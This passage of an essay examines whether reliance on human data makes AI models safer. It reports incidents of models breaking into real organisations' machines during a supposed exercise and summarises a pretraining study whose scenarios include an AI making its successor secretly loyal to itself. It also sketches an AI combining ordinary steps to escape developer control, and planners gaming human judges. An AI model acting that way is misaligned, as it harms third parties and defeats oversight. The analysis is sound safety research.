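The argument that missing data lowers risk assumes that a model with gaps in its knowledge will fail harmlessly. A plumber who has only worked on copper pipes may leave lead ones alone, but may also confidently damage them. Similarly, a model could still carry out plans well in a situation where it no longer behaves as its developers intended.

The four incidents in Anthropic's records may be an example. In a simulated security exercise, breaking into a machine is the right thing to do. The models were supposed to be in such an exercise, but the machines turned out to belong to real organisations, and the models' skills worked just as well on them. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites causes other than unfamiliarity. It attributes three of the four incidents, along with the British one, to poor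 operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A model that fully recognised the situation could still be willing to take such actions.

A model may also learn its values from an unrepresentative sample of people. The survey experiments by Santurkar, Atari and their colleagues showed that models' default answers resemble those of some groups and countries much more than those of others. A chatbot with this skew might give tactless advice, but a system that allocated hospital beds for several countries could override what most of the affected people want. More representative data would help such a system learn what people value, though it wouldn't settle whose values should count when they conflict. The skew also isn't evidence that a model would resist human control, since people in every culture surveyed would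 presumably object to that.

Much of the web's writing about powerful AI systems is science fiction and warnings from safety researchers, because until recently there were no such systems to describe. A model trained on this text might learn to predict that "an AI assistant" would be deceptive and try to avoid being shut down.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training data about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines and other non-human beings negatively, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of their tokens. The AI systems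 behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

The team then gave each model several thousand short scenarios with two possible actions. For example, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the main scenarios, but the team wrote none for the held-out scenarios.

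| Training text about AI | Main scenarios | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. This suggests that web text does more harm through its shortage of stories in which an AI system is tempted to misbehave and decides against it than through the bad examples it contains. Correcting that shortage also takes little training. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with the late addition and 13.2% of the time with the examples included throughout.

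The evidence that frightening stories *cause* bad behaviour is weaker than the study's headline suggests. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The extra bad examples made no difference on the held-out scenarios. After identical post-training, the model trained on them did somewhat better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train away once a model has learned a clear concept of it. Removing existing AI stories lowered the misaligned share from 45% to 31%, which is the clearest sign that those stories do harm.

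The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. When Tice and colleagues instructed the post-trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the models were choosing between two written options, which is very different from working for days with access to real computers. The researchers also used small models and didn't test the kind of reinforcement learning that leading companies rely on.

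### Whether learning from people makes a model safer

Some people in debates about AI risk argue that models' dependence on human data makes them safer. People who write guides usually approve of what they're teaching, so a model that learns its methods from guides learns mostly methods that people accept, along with the usual restraints. For instance, advice on raising money for a business seldom includes threatening the bank's staff. On this view, many of the plans a model can't produce for lack of examples are ones nobody would want it to carry out, and a system that worked out its own methods would be more dangerous.

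Tice and colleagues' results give this reply some support, since examples of good conduct changed their models' choices. But the web also contains guides to fraud and malicious software, written by people who approve of them. A model can also combine acceptable steps into an unacceptable plan. For example, copying a file, renting a server and asking a stranger for help are each ordinary, but an AI system could use them together to escape its developers' control.

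The reply also applies less and less to the way developers train their strongest models. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond human examples, but it also removes some of the restraint those examples provided, because it favours whatever methods score well, whether or not any person has used or approved of them. Having people judge the results restores some protection, but only against plans that look bad to the judges. When OpenAI trained its early summarising models too hard to raise their scores, the scores rose while people liked the summaries less. A capable planner could likewise learn to produce plans that only look safe.
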